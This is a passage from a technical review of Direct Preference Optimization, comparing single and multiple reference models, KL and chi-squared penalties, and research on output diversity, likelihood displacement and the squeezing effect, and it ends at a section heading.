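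The same solution is DPO's target raised to the power β/α, so α/β behaves like a temperature. Ordinary temperature, the setting that users adjust when they want more varied text, flattens the choice of each token separately, and one bad token can derail the rest of an answer. SPL flattens the distribution over whole answers, which preserves their order of probability. The training loss needs only a small change, with α multiplying the tuned model's log-ratio between the two answers and β multiplying the reference's:

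L = −log σ( α log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with β fixed at 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. In all nine plots, SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. When they added sampling rules that discard improbable tokens, SPL still beat every alternative in six of the nine. In short stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model tended to reuse the doctor's name and the family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that were not words. SPL at α/β = 2 gave a similar gain in variety with far less damage to the text.

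Variety also helped on difficult mathematics, provided the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO solved 48.8% within 128 attempts, DPO at a temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1%, and SPL at α/β = 1.1 solved 58.3%. On the hardest MATH problems, DPO solved 28.0% and the best SPL model solved 31.9%. With a single attempt at the easy GSM8K problems, DPO did better, solving 34.2% against 24.3% for SPL at 1.1. When the researchers combined each method with min-p sampling, which discards improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

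They also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. DPO made calibration worse than the SFT model's, but raising α/β during training soon made it better than the SFT model's, at similar accuracy.

These results confirm that a larger entropy weight restores variety without a second reference. They do not settle whether the reference or the preferences had removed it, because the experiments raise α while β stays fixed, which lowers the exponents on π_ref and p by the same factor. In the paper's formula, the loss comes mainly from giving the KL penalty a weight of 0.1 or less, rather than from the penalty itself. Ordinary DPO at β = 1 would reproduce the annotators' proportions whenever the reference was uniform.

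Developers have a reason for using such low weights. Annotators of HH-RLHF disagree with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority preference improves the model by filtering out errors, as a vote would. But if the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, amplifying the majority preference erases the minority's. A preference pair records only which answer won, so DPO cannot distinguish error from differences in taste using the training data alone.

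### Annotators' taste for familiar text

Amplification would matter less if annotators' preferences were scattered at random around the reference's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they lean one way. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues expected annotators to favour conventional wording for the same reason. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

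r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + b · log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and b is the strength of the bias. The log-probability under a pretrained base model stands in for how typical the text is.

To estimate b, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, so that differences in correctness could not explain differences in helpfulness. They then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models and fitted the equation. The estimate of b was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer whose tokens are on average twice as probable would win about 60% of comparisons against an equally correct answer. The earlier example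 of two wordings used this same 60/40 preference, which became 98/2 at β = 0.1.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the target gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + b/β.

Among equally useful answers, the target is the reference raised to a power γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. With b = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. In the seat example, this would raise the probability of "sofa" from 60% in the reference to 99% in the target. More data would not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the bias remains even when the reward is estimated perfectly.

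The effect is harder to estimate for longer answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated b from the log-probability per token, whereas γ applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-word answer, but for a 100-token answer, dividing b by 100 gives a γ of about 1.06, a mild sharpening. It is also unclear how much of b is bias, because answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The data show fairly convincingly that annotators favour probable text, but they are weaker evidence that annotators are wrong to do so.

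If annotators tend to prefer text that is probable under any model trained on the web, this typicality bias is in the preference pairs, and changing the reference model or using several would not remove it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked for US states this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus, but when asked directly, it mostly named California and Texas. The tuned models therefore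 retained at least some of the variety, though ordinary use does not bring it out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for a uniform choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

### When the reference is already narrow

An even split under the reference is a favourable assumption. Suppose instead that the reference uses one wording 99% of the time, and that 60% of annotators prefer the other. At β = 1 the rarer wording gets 1.5% of the target, so the target has little variety because the reference had little. At β = 0.1 the rarer wording gets 37%, and the target is far more varied than the reference. The target splits evenly at β = 0.088. Below that it narrows again, now around the wording most annotators prefer, which reaches 97% at β = 0.05.

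So a weaker penalty reduces variety when annotators prefer the responses the reference model makes most likely, and at first increases it when they prefer others. Typicality bias suggests that annotators usually prefer the likely responses. But this bias is an average over many pairs, so a community whose ordinary wording is rare on the web could well be an exception, if its members were among the annotators.

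The reference may also have lost variety before DPO began, since it is normally the SFT model and, in some model families, SFT removes more diversity than DPO does. Such a reference holds the tuned model to a narrow distribution, and the defence of the reference as the source of variety then applies to the original pretrained model instead. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reliably raises the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt but often brings no comparable gain when the model has many attempts. This pattern fits the worry about lost variety, since one would expect it if training mainly made common answers more common. It is also unclear whether DPO would hold a model even to a good reference, because its loss depends only on differences between answers in the preference pairs.

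## Whether DPO keeps the model close to its reference

Critics and defenders of the single reference both reason from the target distribution, where the KL penalty applies to every possible answer. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term and compares only the answers in the preference pairs, though *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* gives the usual view that including the reference model in the loss imposes the constraint implicitly.

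*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference model assigns each a probability of one third, and the preference pairs compare only the first two. Suppose the best fit to the pairs makes the first answer 1.5 times as probable as the second. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% fits the pairs perfectly, but so does one that gives them 3%, 2% and 95%. The example concerns the paper's own alternative to DPO, but it also holds for DPO, since neither loss depends on the third answer's probability. With a real language model, the pairs leave out nearly all possible answers. The final probabilities of these answers depend on the starting weights, how the network generalises and when training stops.

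### Preferences without exceptions

Even within a pair, β may not limit how far the model moves. Let h be the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss for one pair is then −log σ(βh), and its slope with respect to h is −β · σ(−βh), which approaches zero as h grows but never reaches it.

| h | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.007 | about 10⁻²² |
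| 100 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

If annotators sometimes choose the other answer, those labels push h down, and it settles at a finite value. If they always choose the same answer, no labels push h down, so the best h is infinite and the losing answer's best probability is zero, whatever β is. Azar and colleagues conclude that the regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

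Annotators are often unanimous only because there are few of them. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and disagreement can be detected only by generalising across similar prompts. This affects standard RLHF less than DPO because RLHF has a separate reward model, which DPO lacks. The reward model tends to underfit such labels and gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

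The argument applies to the limit of endless training. β still matters in a run of ordinary length, because the updates from a pair are negligible by h = 10 when β = 1 but continue to about h = 100 when β = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues' remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of the Bradley-Terry reward. That probability cannot exceed one, whereas the reward can grow without limit. The loss for a pair becomes

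(h − 1/(2β))²,

which has its minimum at a finite gap of 0.5 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 0.1. With two answers, an even reference and unanimous annotators, IPO gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, where DPO's optimum is 100% in both cases. If annotators split 60/40, repeated labels partly cancel and the best gap at β = 0.1 is 1. The preferred wording then gets 73% of the output, against 98% in DPO's target.

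Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on small artificial problems, not on language models. One problem had three possible answers, and the data contained one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on a at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, which strengthens training on pairs where the true difference is small and weakens it where the difference is large. If each pair has only one label, two near-synonyms would have the same target gap as a correct answer and a wrong one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers but not how far either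 has moved from the reference.

### Answers the pairs do not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the reverse KL between a DPO model and its reference can be infinite even when DPO has learned the rewards in its data almost perfectly. Their counterexample also has three answers, but here the reference gives the third no probability, so the target gives it none either. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two answers are too low by the same small amount e, so the errors cancel in the DPO loss. Both probabilities are then exp(−e/β) times their target values, and the remainder, 1 − exp(−e/β), goes to the third answer. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third answer 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. A real reference gives the third answer a tiny probability, which makes the KL finite but possibly very large.

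RLHF as usually practised does not have this problem, because the KL penalty applies to answers the model generates during training. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the RLHF optimum satisfies KL ≤ 2R/β. Copying the reference would score at least −R, so the optimum must too. Since its average reward cannot exceed R, its penalty β·KL can be at most 2R.

The coverage constant limits how much more probable a model can make an answer than the reference does. For RLHF, this limit only has to hold for models near the reference. DPO needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage, in which one constant C holds for every model in the class being trained. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most proportional to C times the typical reward error. Since a language model can in principle concentrate on any answer, C can be so large that this guarantee is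 of little use.

They also measured the KL in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with one pass of DPO over the preference data. For comparison, they trained the same models with HyPO, their own method, which adds a KL penalty computed on the model's current outputs to the DPO loss. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

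| Model | Method | KL from the reference | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

At a KL of 69, a summary written by the DPO model is typically about 10³⁰ times as probable under that model as under its reference, even though no summary is longer than 53 tokens. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes, it drifted further from its reference, and HyPO also limited this further drift better than DPO did.

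HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO did, and its summaries won more often, so at least part of DPO's distance from the reference brought no gain in quality. These figures do not prove that DPO overshot its target, because the target may be far from the reference when β is low, and HyPO's additional penalty should reduce the distance in any case. Song and colleagues did not measure output diversity.

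### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty for keeping a model close to its reference, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, apart from constants. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one half, that answer contributes about 6.6 to the KL divergence and 250,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

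Their method, χPO, combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. It includes KL because chi-squared alone fails one of the conditions under which Wang and colleagues could turn a divergence into a DPO-style loss. Wang and colleagues' formula implies that the combined penalty replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u, up to scaling, where u = π_θ/π_ref. This changes a single line of code. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given model depends on how well the reference covers that model, not on how well it covers every model that training might produce. They also show that adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, a popular fix, does not give this guarantee without assumptions that language models fail to meet.

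The penalty that best prevents drift into unfamiliar text also most strongly preserves the reference model's bias toward common forms. At β = 0.1, the dialect form that is 100,000 times rarer than the standard one would need a reward advantage of about 5,000 to become equally likely, compared with 1.15 under the KL penalty alone. Even at β = 0.001, it would need an advantage of about 50.

### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

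DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss permits it because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model.

To see where the probability goes, they used prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They gave three models one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in the reported cases. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No",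 the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants of the same word, such as lower-case "yes". They found similar displacement with IPO and in models that had skipped SFT.

In an example from Song and colleagues, three answers have the internal representations [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1], so the second lies halfway between the others. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer the second answer to the first shifts its weights in the direction from the first to the second, and the third answer lies further in that direction. When the second is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the first, the three probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so both answers in the pair have lost probability to the third, which no annotator saw.

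Song and colleagues consider this desirable when the third answer is better than both, because the model has then extrapolated correctly from mediocre examples. But if the three answers are "Never", "No" and "Yes", the same geometry produces the failure that Razin and colleagues observed. Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. They measure this similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is the inner product of the two answers' summed internal representations minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum.

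When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, displacement moved probability from the preferred refusals to compliant answers, and the model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term. Pairs that differ only in wording or dialect may well have high scores too, in which case training the model to prefer one variant could lower the probability of both. Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs.

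Some of the fall in the chosen answer's probability follows from any move away from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument for this based on the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over chosen answers. If those answers are typical of the reference's own output, this average is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it cannot be positive, and any change to the model lowers the answers' log-probability on average. Song and colleagues object to the premise because they find it more realistic to assume that the reference generates both answers in a pair than that its output matches the preferred ones.

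### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify a mechanism that directly narrows the output. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A training step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token reduces that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gains the most.

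Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. One large training step that penalizes the last token changes them to 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002. The rejected token loses only 0.008, but the two middle tokens, which were not rejected, lose more than half their probability to the first. A step of the same size against the first token would instead make the distribution more even, at 0.886, 0.069, 0.034 and 0.011. Probability therefore concentrates most when the rejected answer was already improbable, as is common when another model or a person wrote it.

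DPO's weighting of pairs does not prevent this, because an answer that was improbable from the start still gets the full initial weight of 0.5. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes weakening the push against a rejected answer only once its probability is very low, since rejections are otherwise useful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that handle images and text, when the model already gives the rejected answer a low probability.

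Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, of rephrasings of both, and of unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. However, eight passes is a long run, and the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form an answer the model would write.

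*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also finds that DPO can move the freed probability to answers outside the training distribution instead of to the preferred ones. Whether this happens depends on the model's capacity, its initialisation and the data.

Squeezing is a third possible cause of narrowing. If two wordings have equal rewards, the target distribution keeps their original ratio, but squeezing can make the more common one dominate even though no annotator preferred it and the reference gave the other a reasonable probability. Critics of the single reference are right that this exaggerates the reference's tendencies, since the tokens that gain probability are the ones the model already favoured. Defenders can reply that a penalty that actually kept the model close to its reference would have prevented the exaggeration. A second reference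 would not obviously help if it also entered the loss only through the listed pairs.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps a single reference model but broadens it by running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that neither is improbable when DPO begins. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against an ordinary SFT model when ChatGPT was the judge. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%. The log-probabilities of the other tracked answers also fell more slowly in the broader model, which suggests that it kept more of the original variety, though the win rates measure only quality.

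## What several reference models do to the target distribution

Adding a second reference model changes the target distribution, whether or not training reaches it. Using several references can widen a target that is too narrow with one, but with the reverse-KL penalty that DPO uses, it can also make the target narrower than it would be with any of the references alone. The result depends on how the formula averages the references' probabilities.

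### Geometric, harmonic and arithmetic means

With several references, the objective has a weighted sum of penalties in place of one:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · Σ_i w_i KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_i(·|x)),

where π_i is the i-th reference and the weights w_i add up to one. Le and colleagues set this problem for DPO but thought an exact solution too difficult, because the KL terms are not linear. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves it in a few lines. All the KL terms average over the same thing, the tuned model's outputs, so the sum can move inside the average:

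Σ_i w_i log(π/π_i) = log π − Σ_i w_i log π_i = log[π / Π_i π_i^(w_i)].

The product in the denominator is the weighted geometric mean of the references. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, F(x), gives a proper distribution π_geo, and the total penalty becomes KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log F(x). Since F(x) does not depend on π, this is the single-reference problem again, and the target is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_geo(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

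F(x) cancels in the DPO loss, as Z(x) does. With two equally weighted references, the exact method is therefore ordinary DPO with the single reference's log-probability replaced by the average of the two references' log-probabilities.

Le and colleagues took a different route and arrived at a different average. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

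Σ_i w_i log(π/π_i) ≤ log Σ_i w_i (π/π_i) = log[π · Σ_i (w_i/π_i)].

The right-hand side overstates the penalty, so the objective is a lower bound on the real one. Maximising that bound gives the same kind of target, but with the weighted harmonic mean, (Σ_i w_i/π_i)⁻¹, as the reference. Le and colleagues note that this mean need not sum to one, but the missing normalising constant also cancels in the loss. The bound is exact only for answers to which all the references give the same probability.

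Under forward KL, the penalty is Σ_i w_i KL(π_i ‖ π), where each term averages over one reference's outputs. Only −Σ_y [Σ_i w_i π_i(y)] log π(y) depends on π, and the bracketed sum is the weighted arithmetic mean of the references, π_ari. The target is therefore the earlier forward-KL formula with π_ari as the reference: β · π_ari(y|x) / (C(x) − r(x, y)).

A simpler option is to compute a separate DPO loss for each reference and average the losses. With two equally weighted references and annotators who split evenly, the best fit gives the two answers the same odds as the geometric mean does. Le and colleagues offer a proof that their harmonic loss is preferable because it corrects wrong rankings faster when the references agree on the direction of the error. But the harmonic loss can correct more slowly even when the references agree. Suppose β = 1, the tuned model gives both answers equal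 probability, one reference gives the chosen and rejected answers 0.5 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.005. Both references imply that the tuned model should move toward the chosen answer, but the harmonic loss weights this correction by 0.75, while the averaged losses weight it by 0.82.

### Answers that all references support, or any of them

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* points out that the geometric mean covers only the intersection of the references' supports. If one reference gives an answer zero probability, the product is zero regardless of the others. The arithmetic mean covers the union, so an answer needs nonzero probability under only one reference. The harmonic mean behaves like the geometric mean here, because a probability near zero has a very large reciprocal, which pulls the mean toward zero.

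As with a single reference, very small probabilities act much like zeros. Suppose a prompt allows a standard wording and two regional ones, and each of two references covers one region. The references have equal weights, and entropy is measured in nats, using natural logarithms.

| | Standard | Region A | Region B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Reference B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
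| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

If annotators like all three wordings equally, these rows are also the targets at every β. The two models have complementary knowledge, which is the situation critics of the single reference have in mind, but the reverse-KL solution makes the output less varied than either model's. It uses the geometric mean, which for each regional wording is √(0.29 × 0.01), or about 0.05, because one of the references hardly uses that wording. The standard wording's mean stays at 0.70, so its share rises when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The harmonic mean, which Le and colleagues' method uses, narrows the output most.

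Adding more references can make this worse. Suppose there are ten references, one for each of ten regional wordings, and each gives a probability of 0.70 to the standard wording, gives 0.29 to its own region's wording, and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The geometric mean gives the standard wording 97%, up from 87% with two references, and the ten regional wordings together less than 3%. The arithmetic mean gives the standard wording 70% and each regional wording 3%.

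The geometric mean widens the output when the references favour different answers. If one reference splits two answers 0.9/0.1 and the other 0.1/0.9, both products are 0.09, and the result is 0.5/0.5. Entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, the highest possible value for two answers. The harmonic and arithmetic means also give an even split. Two models that each strongly favour their own region's word would balance each other in this way, but models trained on much the same web text probably favour the same standard form more often than not.

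A second reference can also help a form that is very rare in the first. In the earlier example, the dialect form was 100,000 times rarer than the standard one. If we add a reference that uses both equally often, the dialect form is only about 316 times rarer under the geometric mean, because the odds under that mean are the geometric mean of the two references' odds. At β = 0.1, 64% of annotators would then have to prefer the dialect form to make it equally likely, compared with 76% before. Under the harmonic mean, the dialect form is still about 33,000 times rarer, and the required share is 74%. If the arithmetic mean served as the reference in ordinary DPO, the dialect form would be only 3 times rarer and the required share would be 53%. The second reference alone would make the two forms equally likely, so the benefit comes from its even split, and combining it with the narrower model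 reduces that benefit.

Unlike the other two, the arithmetic mean is guaranteed to have at least as much entropy as the references have on average. The lemma behind the forward-KL solution implies that the mean's entropy equals the average entropy of the references plus their average divergence from the mean, which cannot be negative. The mean can still have less entropy than the most varied reference, and the target can still narrow once the rewards differ, even under forward KL.

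A single model can also represent the arithmetic mean. SFT minimises a forward KL to its example answers, so a model with enough capacity, trained on a pooled sample of several models' answers, approaches the arithmetic mean of their distributions. Developers could then use that model as the reference in ordinary DPO. The critics want several references for their breadth, and one broadly trained reference could supply it.

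### Long answers and different tokenisers

These examples treat each wording as a complete answer with a moderate probability. Long answers have tiny probabilities, and Le and colleagues note that log-probabilities from different model families can differ by hundreds of units for the same input. Suppose two references give an answer log-probabilities of −200 and −300. The geometric mean of the two probabilities has a log of −250, the arithmetic mean −200.7 and the harmonic mean −299.3. The arithmetic mean therefore depends almost entirely on the higher probability, and the harmonic mean on the lower one.

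If one reference gives both answers in a pair a much lower log-probability than the other does, Le and colleagues' loss is nearly the same as single-reference DPO against that reference. Weaker models usually assign lower probabilities than stronger models to text they did not generate, so the weaker reference may often determine most of the harmonic mean. Only the geometric mean keeps each reference's influence independent of the gap between their log-probabilities.

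Disagreement between references also disturbs the start of training. With two references, the tuned model can start as a copy of only one. If the other reference's gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities is 100 larger, the exact two-reference loss at β = 0.1 starts at about 5 instead of 0.693. Le and colleagues clip the additional references' log-probabilities to a range around the first's, which reduces the problem but also limits what those references can contribute.

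Wu and Echarghaoui combined seven references from five model families in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025). On a dataset with long answers, training with Le and colleagues' weighting failed within five batches because the gradients were no longer valid numbers. The harmonic loss and averaged DPO losses failed in the same way, and a lower learning rate did not help. Both methods trained without trouble on a dataset with shorter answers, so Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that length amplifies the instability.

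Models from different families also tend to have different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A dialect word may be one token for one model and four for another, so their next-token probabilities refer to different units and cannot simply be averaged. DPO avoids part of this problem because its loss needs only the log-probability of each complete answer, which every model can compute with its own tokens. Le and colleagues mix Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on this basis, but do not discuss tokenisers.

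Different tokenisers again cause difficulty when a method works at the level of tokens. Wu and Echarghaoui divide log-probabilities by the length of the answer. If one tokeniser splits an answer into 40 tokens and another into 50, dividing a log-probability of −100 by each model's own count gives −2.5 for one and −2 for the other. An RLHF penalty computed token by token needs a shared vocabulary or some way of matching tokens between models.

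*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* assumes that the answers in preference pairs are sampled from the combined reference, which is easy only for the arithmetic mean. A developer can pick a reference at random according to the weights and use it to generate the whole answer. Annotators would then see regional forms whenever the answer came from a model that produces them. Drawing exact samples from the geometric mean is much harder because its normalising constant F(x) sums over every possible answer. Multiplying next-token probabilities would only approximate the geometric mean, and would require the references to share a vocabulary.

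### The sample-complexity bounds

The main theoretical results in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* concern sample complexity, the number of preference pairs needed for a given accuracy. They compare the model optimal for the true reward with the model optimal for a reward learned from n pairs. The "sub-optimality gap" is how much the two models differ on the full objective, reward minus penalty. The "optimality gap" is how much they differ in average reward alone.

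With reverse KL, the bound on the sub-optimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs, and the bound on the optimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With forward KL, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The proofs assume that rewards lie between zero and a maximum R, that the true reward does not depend on which reference models are used, and that the reward model comes from a finite set of candidates.

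Multiple references do not improve these rates. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had already obtained the 1/n rate for a single reference, improving on the 1/√n of Song and colleagues. The constants are also too large for the bounds to predict real errors. The reverse-KL bound contains the factor 128·R²·e^(4R), which exceeds 10¹² when R is 5.

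The references affect the bound through the coverage constant. For the geometric mean, the global version of this constant is at most the weighted geometric mean of the individual constants. If two equally weighted references have constants of 100,000 and 10, their combination has a constant of at most 1,000. This is better than the poorer reference, but there is no reason to expect an improvement on the better one from the individual constants alone.

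A model can also satisfy these bounds without any variety, because the optimality gap measures only average reward. A model that always gives the highest-reward answer has no shortfall. Under forward KL, the paper reaches its 1/√n rate for the optimality gap by setting β to 1/n. With 50,000 pairs, β would be 0.00002, which is 5,000 times smaller than the common setting of 0.1. At that setting, if the combined reference uses two wordings equally and 60% of annotators prefer one, the other would appear in about one answer in 40,000.

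A corollary in the appendix weakens the case for combining references. It proves that the best value of the objective with several references is at most the weighted average of the best values with each reference alone. In the regional example, with all rewards at zero, the best value is zero with either reference alone but −0.21β with both, because no model can match both. The appendix also suggests choosing the weights for each prompt to maximise this best value. But a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so putting all the weight on one reference always achieves the maximum, though other weights may tie with it. Any reason to combine references for a given prompt must therefore come from something the objective leaves out, such as variety or uncertainty about which reference is better.

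The DPO version of the method uses the geometric mean in the usual loss, or the arithmetic mean in the forward-KL loss of Wang and colleagues. The guarantees carry over to this version only under the further assumption that the difference between the implicit rewards of any two answers stays below a fixed limit. DPO's loss does not enforce such a limit when the labels for a pair are unanimous.

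## Experiments that add, replace or remove the reference model

Le and colleagues found that adding a second and a third reference model improved the tuned model, while Wu and Echarghaoui found that one reference model nearly always did better than seven. Neither set of results includes a measure of output diversity, so both bear more directly on the critics' claims about knowledge and overfitting than on the claim about linguistic variety.

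### How MRPO uses a second reference

Le and colleagues' Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) replaces the single reference in DPO's loss with the harmonic mean of several references. The tuned model starts as a copy of the first reference. MRPO also clips the additional references and weights each one by its confidence.

With a clipping limit ε, the second reference's log-probability for an answer must lie between (1 + ε) and (1 − ε) times the first's. If the first gives −200 and ε is 0.05, any value from the second below −210 becomes −210, and any value above −190 becomes −190. The limit differs between the two answers in a pair:

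ε(y) = ε_max · |Σ_k log π_k(y|x)| / (|Σ_k log π_k(y_w|x)| + |Σ_k log π_k(y_l|x)|).

The two limits add up to ε_max, which Le and colleagues usually set to 0.1, and the less probable answer gets the larger share. They reason that a low probability is a sign of an unreliable reference, so the method should explore further from it.

The weight of each reference is proportional to |log π_k(y_w|x) − log π_k(y_l|x)|, the absolute difference between its log-probabilities for the two answers.

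Suppose the first reference gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −200 and −210, and the second gives them −150 and −240. The gaps are 10 and 90, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Clipping moves the second reference's values to about −191 and −222, and the harmonic means are −197.7 and −221.7, a gap of 24. The tuned model starts with the first reference's gap of 10, so at β = 0.1 its margin is −1.4 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.80, compared with 0.5 at the start of DPO. The second reference raises the target gap for pairs on which it agrees strongly with the annotators and lowers it for pairs on which it disagrees.

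MRPO's confidence weights and clipping both limit what a more varied reference can contribute. In the earlier example, a dialect form was 100,000 times rarer than the standard form under the first reference, while a second reference used both equally often. The second reference's gap is zero, so its confidence weight is also zero and it has no effect. With fixed equal weights it would have an effect, but clipping would let it raise the dialect form's probability only from one in 100,000 to about three in 100,000. Clipping allows larger changes for long answers because the limit is a percentage of the log-probability. For example, a shift from −200 to −190 multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000.

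The confidence weights also depend on length. If one answer is 50 tokens longer than the other, a model that averages a log-probability of −1 per token has a gap of about 50, and a weaker model that averages −2 has a gap of about 100. The weaker model gets twice the weight for a reason unrelated to the quality of either answer.

### MRPO's accuracy on preference pairs

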